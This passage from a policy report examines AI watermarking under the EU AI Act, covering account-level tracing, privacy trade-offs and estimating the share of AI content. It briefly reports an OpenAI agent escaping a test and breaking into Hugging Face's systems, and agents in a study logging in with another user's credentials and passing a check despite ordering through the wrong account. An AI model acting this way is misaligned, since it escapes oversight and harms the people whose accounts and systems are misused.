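Companies must offer their detectors free of charge, and must make them available to the general public if the public may see the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations always get free, unlimited access.

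Text watermark detectors are the main exception to public access. Because they are less reliable and may mislead people, the European Commission allows companies to restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need. These experts include law enforcement, the media and educational institutions. The restriction is supposed to end when better detectors become standard. Until then, police may be able to check a threatening letter for a watermark while the person accused of writing it cannot.

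Two less prominent rules could be important in a dispute. A detector must state, where feasible, whether its result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else, and users must be able to download a digitally signed copy of the result. The signed copy includes a hash of the file, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. This would let a newspaper prove months later that the detector had produced a particular result for a particular file, though not that the result was correct.

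Under the other rule, a company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still recognises old marks, and a company that closes without a successor must hand its detector to the authorities. Otherwise a mark could become unreadable before a case about it reached court.

#### Tests without a pass mark

Marks must withstand ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. Companies must also test their marks against attempts to remove or copy them. But the European Commission sets no numerical standard for either requirement. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, each company uses its own and decides which attacks are plausible.

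The Code calls for "low error rates" but doesn't define "low". A company could apply the word to the 1% false positive rate in OpenAI's published tests or to the far lower rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose. Someone accused because of a match would need to know the actual rate. The Code requires companies to give their documentation to market surveillance authorities on request, but it doesn't expressly require them to publish error rates.

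This gap is serious if marks are to be used as evidence. It is easier to defend if they are only meant to inform readers, because a common standard set too early could lock in weak techniques. The Code does require companies to measure their errors on texts and images of different kinds and sizes, which should make it harder to rely on a single average that hides poor results.

#### One check for many providers

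Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make sure fact-checkers don't have to try each company's detector in turn. They can adopt a standard method for sending queries to the right detector, run a shared detector, put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, or choose another method that works comparably well.

If a signpost points to a detector that only one company uses, anyone can see which company's system made the content, even though the Code encourages but does not require providers to record their names. That could be the most useful part of the scheme for an investigator, provided the signpost is as hard to fake as the watermark it points to.

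### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission's list. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, with 56 organisations signing both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and a few are unexpected, such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council.

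Several large providers have not signed the providers' section: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok), and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Not signing doesn't break the law, and a company can mark its output without signing. Massin lists Apple and ElevenLabs, for instance, as SynthID partners.

Companies that haven't signed the Code have to show that their own methods are good enough. The European Commission expects them to compare those methods with the Code's measures and to answer more requests for information. The authorities will mainly check whether signatories have done what the Code requires, and may count signatories' efforts in their favour when setting a fine.

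The Code is less useful to investigators because some providers have not signed it. Its February deadline for easier checking binds only signatories, so a fact-checker may still have to approach non-signatories such as Midjourney or xAI separately. The AI Act itself, however, requires every provider's marks to be interoperable as far as feasible.

### What a mark has to reveal

Article 50 requires a mark to show only that AI generated or manipulated the content. The European Commission says the duty focuses on how the content was made, "not on who created the content". Providers don't have to record a full history of the file. The Commission also says providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking and detection.

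A provider therefore could not use Article 50 to justify putting an account number in its watermark. It would need another reason that satisfied data protection law, and whether such a reason exists is part of the wider dispute about privacy.

Under Article 50(1), which covers systems that interact directly with people, the Commission's guidelines call for an AI agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A hotel that receives a booking request from an agent, for example, should be able to learn whose agent it is. One of the Commission's reasons is accountability for what the agent does. This disclosure happens during the interaction, however, and need not leave any trace in the texts or images the agent produces.

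Laws elsewhere require marks to carry more information about the source. China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 to cover realistic synthetic media. California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024, and AB 853 later delayed its start to 2 August 2026. The table compares what each law requires of the hidden mark, using India's February 2026 rules and California's law as amended in October 2025.

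| Law | Starting date | Content covered | What the hidden mark must reveal | Must it name the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Text, images, audio and video | That AI generated or manipulated the content | No |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, with the hidden mark in file metadata | That the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number | No |
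| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Realistic images, audio and video | A unique identifier that points to the service's system, where technically feasible | No |
| California's SB 942 with AB 853 | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video from systems with more than a million monthly users | The provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier | No |

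A California mark should identify the model that made an image, but an EU mark may omit that information. SB 942 and the Indian rules would not help with the Hoskins column because they do not cover text.

The identifiers may be more important than the names. If a provider gives every image its own number and records which account received it, the number can lead to the account without the mark containing any personal information. This depends on someone keeping the record, which China's measures require in one situation. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep a log of who received it for at least six months.

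### When everyone knew the source

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. Some of the victims were children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

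People made the images with Grok and spread them on X, so the tool and the service were known from the start without a watermark. X was also well placed to find the accounts that had requested the images. The dispute was about who should be held responsible for them.

X announced at the start of January that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The principle of holding users responsible is sound. A person who uploads a child's photograph and asks for a sexual version has made a deliberate choice, and should not escape blame because a company made it easy.

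Regulators were more interested in the company's choices. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the risks its services create, as Bellissens explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026). X can breach that duty regardless of who typed the request. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

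American officials made similar accusations. In a letter on 16 January, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of the images. More than 30 state attorneys general accused Grok of making abuse "as easy as the click of a button", according to Quartz.

Both positions can be true, since a user may have committed a crime and the company may also have failed to take reasonable precautions. Proof that Grok made an image does not show how to divide the blame between them. That requires evidence from risk assessments and safety tests, and evidence of what the company knew before it released the feature. According to IT-Online, the Commission had already questioned X about Grok the previous September, including about the chatbot's antisemitic output. Those questions make it harder to argue that nobody had raised concerns about Grok, though they do not show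 that X expected the undressing images.

X's response on 9 January shows that identifying users doesn't prevent misuse on its own. X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, whose payment details might make them easier to trace. But people could still use similar functions elsewhere, including on Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. Even if X had closed those routes, a subscriber could have made the same harmful image as before.

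Marks would have been more useful once people copied the images to other sites, where their origin was less obvious. Marking the images would not have made them lawful, since the European Commission's guidelines state that a label does not affect whether content is illegal, and use suspected child sexual abuse material as the example.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI tools that digitally undress people. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules of this kind or should enforce those it already has, and treats the Commission's investigation of X as a test of enforcement. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its own Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

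## The case for tracing content to an account, and the privacy case against it

Someone who finds an abusive Grok image outside X may learn from a watermark which service it came from. But a large service has millions of customers, and a watermark they all share cannot identify which customer made the image.

Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, argue for account-level tracing with the example of a romance scam. A fraudster connects a bot to ChatGPT and uses it to charm people into sending money. The victims are unlikely to check the messages for a watermark. A messaging platform could detect the watermark and ban the bot, but the fraudster could move to another platform. If the watermark also identified the fraudster's ChatGPT account, OpenAI could close it and the police would have a lead.

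Tracing could also help when nobody meant any harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the example of a customer-retention agent that ends up harassing people after finding that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations. If the recipients could reach its owner, the owner might stop it at once. In a real case in 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test, but Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the traffic to OpenAI. The source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

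The paper accepts that investigators can already solve individual cases like these by combining platform and payment records, network logs and legal demands. But it argues that each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, and that agents can cause incidents much faster than investigators can resolve them.

### Three routes to an account

#### A payload or key for each account

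Tracing with a payload takes four steps:

1. The provider gives each account a number and keeps a table of which number belongs to whom.
2. Whenever the account generates something, the software writes that number into the watermark.
3. An investigator sends the provider a suspicious item, and the provider's decoder reads the number.
4. The provider looks the number up in its table.

Alternatively, the provider can give each account its own watermark key. The mark then contains no number, and the provider tries every key on the suspicious item until one matches. In both versions the provider has to keep a list of accounts, but doesn't need to keep anything its customers wrote. The investigator receives an account identifier and, ideally, a measure of how strong the match is.

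#### A search of stored output records

A provider that keeps a complete log of every prompt and response can look up whether its model wrote a disputed passage, rather than estimate it from a statistical signal. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) treats such a log as the ideal against which to judge watermarks, but describes it as unrealistic in practice.

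This route requires the provider to record each output with its time and account. The investigator supplies the passage and a likely date, and receives a list of matching sessions, which someone still has to interpret. If a woman pastes a threatening letter into a chatbot and asks for a summary with quotations, the reply will repeat parts of the threat, and a search may return her account as well as the sender's. The times of the two sessions should show who had the text first.

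Searching for exact words is harder once someone has edited them. For agents that are still active, *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes that an authorised body, such as a police force, plant a distinctive code to search for in a message the agent will read, for example "RMA-7T4Q19" in a customer-support reply. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code appears in the provider's log. The police send the provider the code and a narrow time window, and the provider returns the session and the account. If the operator may be filtering out unusual codes, the police can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and style that the agent needs to do its task.

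This requires the provider to log inputs as well as outputs, which goes beyond the optional records described in the EU's Code. It also works only if a provider hosts the agent's model, and it would not help with a newspaper column already in print.

#### A legal demand for account records

An account identifier may be little more than an email address. To find out who is behind it, the police or a claimant can make a legal demand for the provider's records, such as a name, payment details and log-in times. This works only if the provider kept those records and still has them when the demand arrives.

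A demand to identify the account behind a piece of content can succeed without a watermark if the provider can find the account through its other records, as OpenAI did in the Hoskins case. But whoever makes the demand has to know which provider to ask.

| Route | What the provider must keep | What the investigator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Account payload | The watermark key and a table of account numbers | An account identifier, if enough of the number survives |
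| Separate key for each account | Every account's key | The account or accounts whose keys match |
| Search of output records | Outputs, times and accounts, plus inputs if the search uses a planted code | Matching sessions and their accounts |
| Legal demand | Identity, payment and log-in records | Whatever the provider holds about the account |

### Telling 100 million accounts apart

A provider with 100 million accounts needs a payload of at least 27 binary digits, or bits, to give each account a different number. A 26-bit number can take only about 67 million values, while a 27-bit number can take about 134 million.

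If the provider gives each account a separate key, it has to guard against chance matches. Suppose it tests one text against all 100 million keys and wants at most a 1% chance that any innocent account matches. The error rate for each key must be 0.01 divided by 100 million, or 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of about 6.4. For a single shared key with an error rate of 10⁻⁵, the threshold is only 4.3.

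A higher threshold requires a longer text. With 50% favoured tokens in unmarked text and 65% in marked text, as in the earlier example, the expected score for T tokens is

z = (0.65T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.3√T

The expected score of a marked text reaches the threshold for naming an account at about 450 tokens, and the threshold for recognising the provider's shared key at about 200. At those lengths, about half of marked texts would score below the average and miss the threshold. To detect 95% of marked texts, the provider would need about 700 tokens to name an account and about 380 to recognise its shared key.

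Adding accounts only slightly increases the length of text needed to identify one. With a billion accounts, the 450 tokens would rise to about 500. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for watermarks that do not change the model's overall choice of words, the length needed grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts and shrinks as the text becomes less predictable.

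Their method names an account only when the text is so unlikely that an innocent account's key would almost never have produced it. With 100 million accounts and a 1% overall risk of naming an innocent one, the model must have had less than a one-in-10-billion chance of writing those exact words. If every token were as unpredictable as a coin toss, 34 tokens would be enough. That is far fewer than 450, but it applies only to text that nobody has edited. How long a text must be for the mark to survive edits as well is still an open problem.

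Li and colleagues also prove that some texts are long enough to show that a model wrote them but too short to show which account asked for them. In the favoured-word example, these are texts of roughly 200 to 450 tokens. A single message from a romance scammer would often be too short to show either. A victim who kept the whole conversation could give investigators much more usable text, provided that one account generated all of it.

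Trying 100 million keys also takes a lot of computing. That might be acceptable in one criminal case, but Cohen and colleagues consider it too slow for routine checks. Their design assigns two keys to each bit of the account number, one for 0 and one for 1. A 27-bit account number needs 54 keys, and the software marks each text with 27 of them. The detector reads the number by checking which key in each pair fits. Because all 27 marks have to share the same text, tracing needs a longer passage than detecting AI use does.

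### How well payloads work in text

A payload is useful only if the decoder gets every bit of the number right. If it reads each bit correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will recover a full 32-bit number only about 38% of the time.

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits so the decoder can repair some mistakes. It also spreads each bit across many more words. In 200-token passages of news-like text from Llama-3-8B, its decoder recovered the complete 32-bit number 89.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method, BiMark.

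That test included only marked text. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, object that most research on payloads also assumes the text is marked. An investigator doesn't know in advance whether a text carries a mark, and many decoders will return a number even for text a person wrote. When Park and colleagues also required their system to detect the mark at a 1% false positive rate, the share of 32-bit numbers it recovered fell to 71.2%.

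The risk that a random number read from unmarked text will match a customer's account depends on the share of possible numbers in use. With 100 million accounts and a 27-bit payload, that share is about 75%, so a random reading would usually match an account. With 32 bits and randomly assigned numbers, it is only about 2.3%. If the presence check wrongly passes 1% of unmarked texts, about one unmarked text in 4,300 would then be traced to an innocent customer. A provider should therefore use more bits than it needs to give each account a number.

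Even light editing can ruin a payload. Gloaguen and colleagues tested 32-bit marks in passages of 250 to 350 tokens, using settings that had little effect on writing quality. Once 10% of the words had changed, none of the methods recovered complete numbers at a useful rate. Their own method still read about 71% of individual bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It read 51% correctly after another model paraphrased the text.

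Park and colleagues report much better results for embedding a 16-bit number in 200 tokens. Their decoder recovered the number 86.0% of the time after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 44.2% after they replaced 20%. The experiments are hard to compare because Gloaguen and colleagues did not test WeaveMark, which appeared later, and Park's team let the model choose its words more freely, which leaves more room for a mark. A 16-bit number also distinguishes only 65,536 accounts, far too few for a service like ChatGPT.

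### Images do better

In *CLaW*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave each of a million simulated users a 48-bit number and accepted a match if at least 44 bits agreed. Their system traced 98.5% of marked images to the right user and wrongly matched 0.05% of unmarked images to a user. In separate tests with a million users, it traced 96.5% of images from one generator and 98.0% from another after ordinary changes such as compression and cropping.

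The system read 99% of the bits correctly in screenshots, but only about 84% in photographs of a screen, or roughly 40 out of 48. A typical photograph would therefore miss the 44-bit threshold.

The largest services also have far more than a million users. If unmarked images produced random bits, about 0.08% of them would match at least one of a million random numbers, which is close to the measured rate. With 100 million users, the same threshold would wrongly match about 7% of unmarked images. Raising it to 45 bits would reduce this to about 0.7%. In the million-user test, the stricter threshold lowered the share of images traced from 98.5% to 97.3%, which seems a loss worth accepting before accusing anyone.

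### When several people combine their outputs

Three people might each ask ChatGPT for part of a fraudulent document and then combine the parts. Cohen and colleagues want a tracing system to identify at least one of them without implicating anyone outside the group.

They adapt a method for tracing leaked films. A distributor hides a different code in each reviewer's copy, with one letter of the code in each scene. Reviewers who leak a film together can choose scenes from any of their copies, but every scene still carries a letter from one of their codes. The distributor designs the codes so that any such mixture can be traced to at least one of the leakers. The distributor can't guarantee finding them all, because the group might leak one member's copy.

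*On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) covers media files that people have made by averaging their copies. Its codes are meant to identify everyone who contributed a copy.

This protection requires much more marked text. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the amount grows faster than the square of the number of conspirators, so planning for ten takes more than four times as much text as planning for five. Their proofs describe how the amount grows and do not translate directly into a word count for a real investigation.

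### An account is still not a person

Even if the payload is read perfectly, it leads to another victim when the fraudster used a stolen account, and only to a household or an office when several people share the account. Log-in times, devices and payments can help distinguish these people, but the watermark contains none of that information. Account tracing could also make stolen accounts more valuable to criminals by giving them more reason to avoid using their own.

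AI agents can use the wrong person's account even when nobody has stolen it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tests what happens when an agent's memory contains another user's log-in details. In one run, an agent working for a user called Denise logged in as another user, Norman, and edited 54 of his threads. An investigator looking only at the service's records could reasonably conclude that Norman had made the edits. In another run, an agent passed the test's official check even though it had placed an order through someone else's account.

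An account match can justify asking the provider to preserve its records or asking the account holder questions, but an accusation also needs evidence about who was using the account at the time.

### Data about systems and data about people

In its comments on the draft Code, WITNESS proposed separating two kinds of data. System provenance, which would be mandatory, covers the tools and models involved, what they did and in what order. Personal or contextual provenance covers anything that leads back to an individual, an original source file or identifying circumstances. Systems would leave this out unless the person concerned had chosen to include it.

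Under this proposal, a record could state that a person edited an image without stating who. Companies could also remove personal information from an existing record if the person asked or the record did not need it, but they would have to keep the system information. WITNESS argued that the draft, by making the whole record optional, gave up accountability to protect privacy when the rules could have provided both.

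Some useful evidence is personal. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the picture a user uploaded from the image an AI system made with it. Software subtly alters the upload before generation, and a decoder later reconstructs it from the result. The researchers tested this on two old image generators, Pix2Pix and CycleGAN. In the hypothetical case, the recovered photograph might show which of the woman's pictures the perpetrator had used, and so who could have had it. The same technique could expose the private photograph behind a harmless or politically sensitive image.

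WITNESS also expected governments outside Europe to copy the Code, including some with no equivalent of European data protection law, and warned that "gaps in the primary layer will travel". It mentioned people who would face harm if their information became public. These could include a dissident who uses a chatbot to translate a leaflet, or a source who uses one to summarise a document for a journalist. If the text carried an account number, a government that obtained a copy could demand the customer's name from the provider. The leaflet would have to be long enough and largely unedited for the number to be readable, but translations often are.

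Leaving the number out would not guarantee anonymity. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 31% of Reddit texts from the text alone. The average across authors was lower, at 24%, because active users contributed more of the texts and were easier to identify. This weakens the privacy argument a little, because some writers can already be identified from their writing.

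But the study also found, in support of the argument, that every system tested named fewer authors when Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified their writing as partly or wholly AI-generated. The difference may have other causes, but it would be expected if AI rewriting makes a person's style harder to recognize. A dissident might use a chatbot to disguise their style, and an account number in the watermark would undo that protection.

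### Profiling with a public detector

A watermark can reveal something about a person even if it contains no account number. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who runs a detector over another person's public posts. The posts already carry the name of the person who wrote them, so a yes or no for each one is enough to show which subjects the writer needs AI help with. A fraudster could use this to write more convincing phishing messages, and an opponent could use it to embarrass the writer.

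Account payloads would make public detectors more dangerous. Suppose a civil servant uses the same account for a signed blog and an anonymous complaint about their department. Anyone who could read the payload would see the same number in both texts and could identify the complainant from the blog, without the provider's help.

A provider could prevent this by giving each output its own random number instead of giving each account a fixed one, but that takes more bits. If 100 million accounts each produced 1,000 texts, the provider would need at least 37 bits, and more to keep chance matches rare. The provider's private table linking outputs to accounts would also record when each customer used the service. Fixed account numbers would not require that record.

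### Who should hold the key

Huang and colleagues propose detection keys that work only on certain subjects. The provider's software classifies each output by topic and ties the watermark to that topic. A conference organiser could then receive a key for papers in one field, but could not tell marked text from unmarked text on any other subject. This would limit profiling by outsiders, but a key holder could still misuse the key within the permitted subject, and the provider would keep a master key for all subjects.

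Supporters of account tracing could go further and have the provider encrypt the account number before putting it in the watermark, with a court or another independent body holding the key. Police with a detector could establish that the text was marked, but would need a court's approval to learn the account.

Sealing a number in text is difficult because text has little room for it. Encryption that prevents the provider from reopening what it sealed typically produces a few hundred bits, while Park's and Gloaguen's teams tested payloads of up to 64 bits. It would be more practical to put a short random number in the text and encrypt the provider's table instead. The court would then control access to the table, as long as the provider kept no other copy.

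Court control protects well against a curious employee or an overreaching police officer, but it offers little protection to a dissident whose own country's courts would approve the request. Dividing the key between bodies in several countries might help, although someone would still have to decide which countries' requests to honour.

Searching logs adds nothing to the text, but the provider must store what its customers asked and received, which reveals far more about them than a table of account numbers. The method in *Who Owns This Agent?* limits each search to a narrow period, accepts requests only from authorised bodies and keeps a record for audit. A company that wanted to keep as little personal information as possible might still prefer payloads.

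### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of account payloads need to show that payloads would help catch people whom other methods miss. OpenAI found the accounts in the Hoskins operation without a payload, so that case doesn't show this. Researchers could review closed investigations in which the police had AI-generated material but no suspect. They could then estimate how often a payload would have survived, how often a log search would have found the account anyway, and how often the account turned out to be stolen or shared.

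Providers could also test the error rates of tracing at full scale. A provider might mix texts from consenting customers with unmarked ones, have people edit them in ordinary ways, and ask independent auditors to count how often tracing named the right account, the wrong one or nobody. To address the privacy concerns, each provider could publish how many tracing requests it received from each government, how many it refused and how many led to someone who had done nothing wrong.

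The evidence so far makes account payloads much easier to defend for images than for text. Image payloads survive common changes and leave spare bits, while text payloads often fail after the editing any careful writer does. For text, a targeted log search backed by a legal demand looks more useful, if the provider already has a good reason to keep the logs.

More accurate tracing would not fully resolve the disagreement. It would protect innocent customers from false matches, but it would also put dissidents in greater danger, because they would be identified more reliably. Before building such a system, a provider with customers around the world would have to decide which governments could use it.

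## The case for measuring AI content instead of accusing individuals

An investigator usually needs a long text with little editing to trace an account. Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks for the easier task of measuring how much of the material on a platform, in a university or in a scientific archive comes from AI.

The favoured-word watermark shows why measuring AI content is easier than accusing individuals. A marked message of 25 words should contain about 16 favoured words, and an unmarked one 12 or 13. That gap is well within the range of chance, so nobody could fairly accuse the sender. Now suppose a platform carries 10,000 such messages and 2,000 of them are marked. Chance alone would give about 125,000 favoured words out of 250,000. The actual count would be around 132,500, which is 30 standard deviations higher.

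The comparison with wastewater testing is inexact. Epidemiologists need an independent source to calibrate their estimates of infections from the amount of virus in a sewer. Susser and colleagues think watermarks largely avoid this step, because a watermark's designers control both how it is inserted and how the detector reads it. They are right about unmarked text, but they overstate the case for marked text because the designers can't control what people do to it afterwards.

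The count of favoured words also depends on the strength of the mark, so the 132,500 in the example could equally come from 4,000 messages with a mark half as strong. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in single texts that mix human and AI writing, the marked share cannot be determined from counts of favoured words when the strength of the mark is unknown. Some other watermarks give each word a score on a continuous scale, and with those the share can usually be recovered.

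### Five questions about using marks

Susser and colleagues compare the two uses of watermarks on evidence, friction, audience, risks and incentives.

They worry that people misread probabilistic evidence. A professor who hears that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI text may conclude that the student cheated. A court can call experts to explain such a number, but most universities have no equivalent. Measuring the total amount of AI content doesn't require judging any individual.

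One person may be able to remove one watermark, but removing them across a whole platform takes much more work, so a measure of the platform's total AI content is harder to distort. Publishing that total might also make readers more careful.

The danger of opening a detector to the public matters less when the detector is used to estimate the total amount of AI content on a platform. But the estimate requires a representative sample of the platform's content, which often only the platform can supply. Susser and colleagues therefore expect measurement to work best where the platform wants to know the total.

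They see complacency as the main risk of measurement. Watermarks are easy to add, so a government could require them to look active while avoiding the harder decisions about AI content. The count would also miss output from models that people run without a watermark.

One argument for measurement is that people resist it less than surveillance. Employees might object if their employer could check each document for AI use, but mind a company-wide total less. AI companies might oppose a rule to label every item more strongly than a rule to disclose totals. This argument seems optimistic if the totals have consequences. The provider with the most reliable watermark would have the highest measured share of a platform's AI content, while a provider that marked its output badly would appear to produce little of it.

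### From flagged items to a share

Because of false positives and false negatives, the share of items that a detector flags is not the share that exists. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. If p is the true share, the flagged items consist of the AI items that the detector finds and the human items that it gets wrong:

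observed rate = detection rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of the papers in an archive, with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 60%. Then p, the estimated share of AI papers, is (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 19%. In an archive of 10,000 papers, that is about 1,860 AI papers. Of the 1,200 flagged papers, roughly 1,120 are AI papers and about 80 are human papers flagged by mistake. The archive can estimate p without knowing which flags are wrong, whereas accusing every flagged author would include those 80 mistakes.

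The estimate does depend on the detection rate. If the true rate were 40%, the same 12% would imply a share of 28%, and if it were 80%, a share of 14%. Testing more papers would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in the detection rate.

A detection rate that changes unnoticed is worse, because it can create a false trend. Suppose the share of AI papers stays at 19%, but authors start to edit their drafts more heavily and the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. The detector would then flag about 8.3% of papers. An archive that still assumed a 60% detection rate would calculate a share of 12% and report that AI use had dropped by a third.

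Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) stress in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that a test's error rates are themselves estimates, so even a carefully tested detector leaves some doubt. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa, where a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants. Correcting for the test's error rates reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

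*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies this lesson to web pages. It estimates the detectors' errors and the share of AI-generated pages together, so uncertainty about the detectors widens the range it reports.

### Preprints

Susser and colleagues discuss scientific publishing as one of two scenarios. arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not yet been reviewed, because its moderators could not handle the number of AI-written ones. arXiv judged the problem by rough observation, but Susser and colleagues suggest that it could have used watermarks to measure it, and that sites could later use them to check whether authors follow their rules on AI use.

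Researchers have for some time estimated the share of AI writing in collections of text without relying on watermarks. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) did this for peer reviews at AI conferences, using the frequency of adjectives such as "commendable" and without classifying any single review. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied an estimator of this kind to arXiv papers from before language models were in use, so the true share was zero. The estimates were 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the others. Without a correction for this error, a comparison of the two groups would have shown about seven times as much AI writing in review papers.

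Estimates also depend on what counts as AI use. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) concludes that around 10% of papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more, showed signs of AI involvement. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the figure for open-access biomedical papers at 89% by the end of 2025. AI use certainly grew in between, and the fields differ, but the second study was also designed to detect usage that earlier methods missed, including light assistance that leaves only a slight excess of typical AI vocabulary. A journal could reasonably tolerate 89% of authors using AI to polish their English and still be alarmed if 10% had let a model write the paper.

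### Music on Deezer

In the other scenario, a music streaming service publishes the share of AI music in each genre or royalty pool. Listeners and advertisers could respond to the figures without the service removing any songs.

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes figures of this kind for its whole catalogue, using forensic detection rather than watermarks. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), its software looks for artefacts, usually inaudible, that music generators leave in their recordings.

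The number of AI tracks uploaded to Deezer has grown quickly. TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* reports 10,000 a day in January 2025 and 50,000 a day in November. By June 2026 Deezer was receiving about 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports a total of more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026.

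According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer first wanted to know whether the AI tracks reflected a new musical genre or a change in young people's taste. It stopped recommending them to see how many people sought them out, and found that about 70% of their streams were fraudulent. For all of 2025, Deezer puts the figure at up to 85%, compared with 8% across its entire catalogue. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of all streams, although that partly reflects Deezer's decision not to recommend them.

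This fraud is hard to detect by checking one song at a time. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that fraudsters used to play a few songs millions of times, which looked suspicious. With AI, they can spread the fake plays thinly across a huge number of songs.

Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Correcting for those errors would change an observed AI share of 50% only to 50.1%. But the error rates may not hold for unfamiliar generators. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, by Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), reported 99.8% accuracy for an early classifier and warned that unfamiliar generators and altered audio could still defeat such tools. If a new generator produced a fifth of the AI uploads and the detector missed them all, an observed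 50% would mean a true share of about 63%. Deezer says it has made progress in detecting music from unfamiliar generators, but it has published no detection rate for them.

Deezer's example supports measurement, but the company also judges individual tracks. It labels AI tracks and keeps them out of recommendations, and in July it announced it would delete those used for fraud or not streamed for six months. At an error rate just under one in 10,000, Deezer could wrongly flag nearly nine tracks on a day with 90,000 human uploads. It applies its labels to whole albums to reduce such mistakes.

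### Laws that forget the detector

A population estimate needs a working detector with known error rates, and legislators have rarely asked for either. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collected 49 documents, mostly American, from January 2022 to 3 January 2025. Forty-three were bills or laws, of which only seven were enacted, and the other six documents were policy papers and an executive order. Two researchers classified what each document required, and their agreement was high (0.86, where 1 is perfect).

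Fourteen of the bills called for hidden marks, but only two, both Californian, mentioned any way of detecting them. Read literally, the other 12 would allow a mark that nobody could find. Ten of the 43 bills mentioned robustness, meaning how well a mark survives changes. No bill mentioned any other technical property or dealt with false positives. Five used the word "watermark" without defining it.

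Seven bills would have banned the removal of marks, and only one required intent to conceal. Under the others, someone who compressed a photograph might have broken the law.

The study covers a period before the EU's Code of Practice, which requires detectors and tests of their errors. But companies may withhold the results from the public, so an independent researcher might still lack the detection rate needed for the formula.

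Fábrega and colleagues also want policymakers to explain how identifying AI content would reduce harms such as fraud and plagiarism, which people also commit without AI. Deezer's experience partly supports their point. It withholds royalties from fraudulent streams whether a person or AI made the song, so it has to recognise fake listening.

### Who gets a remedy

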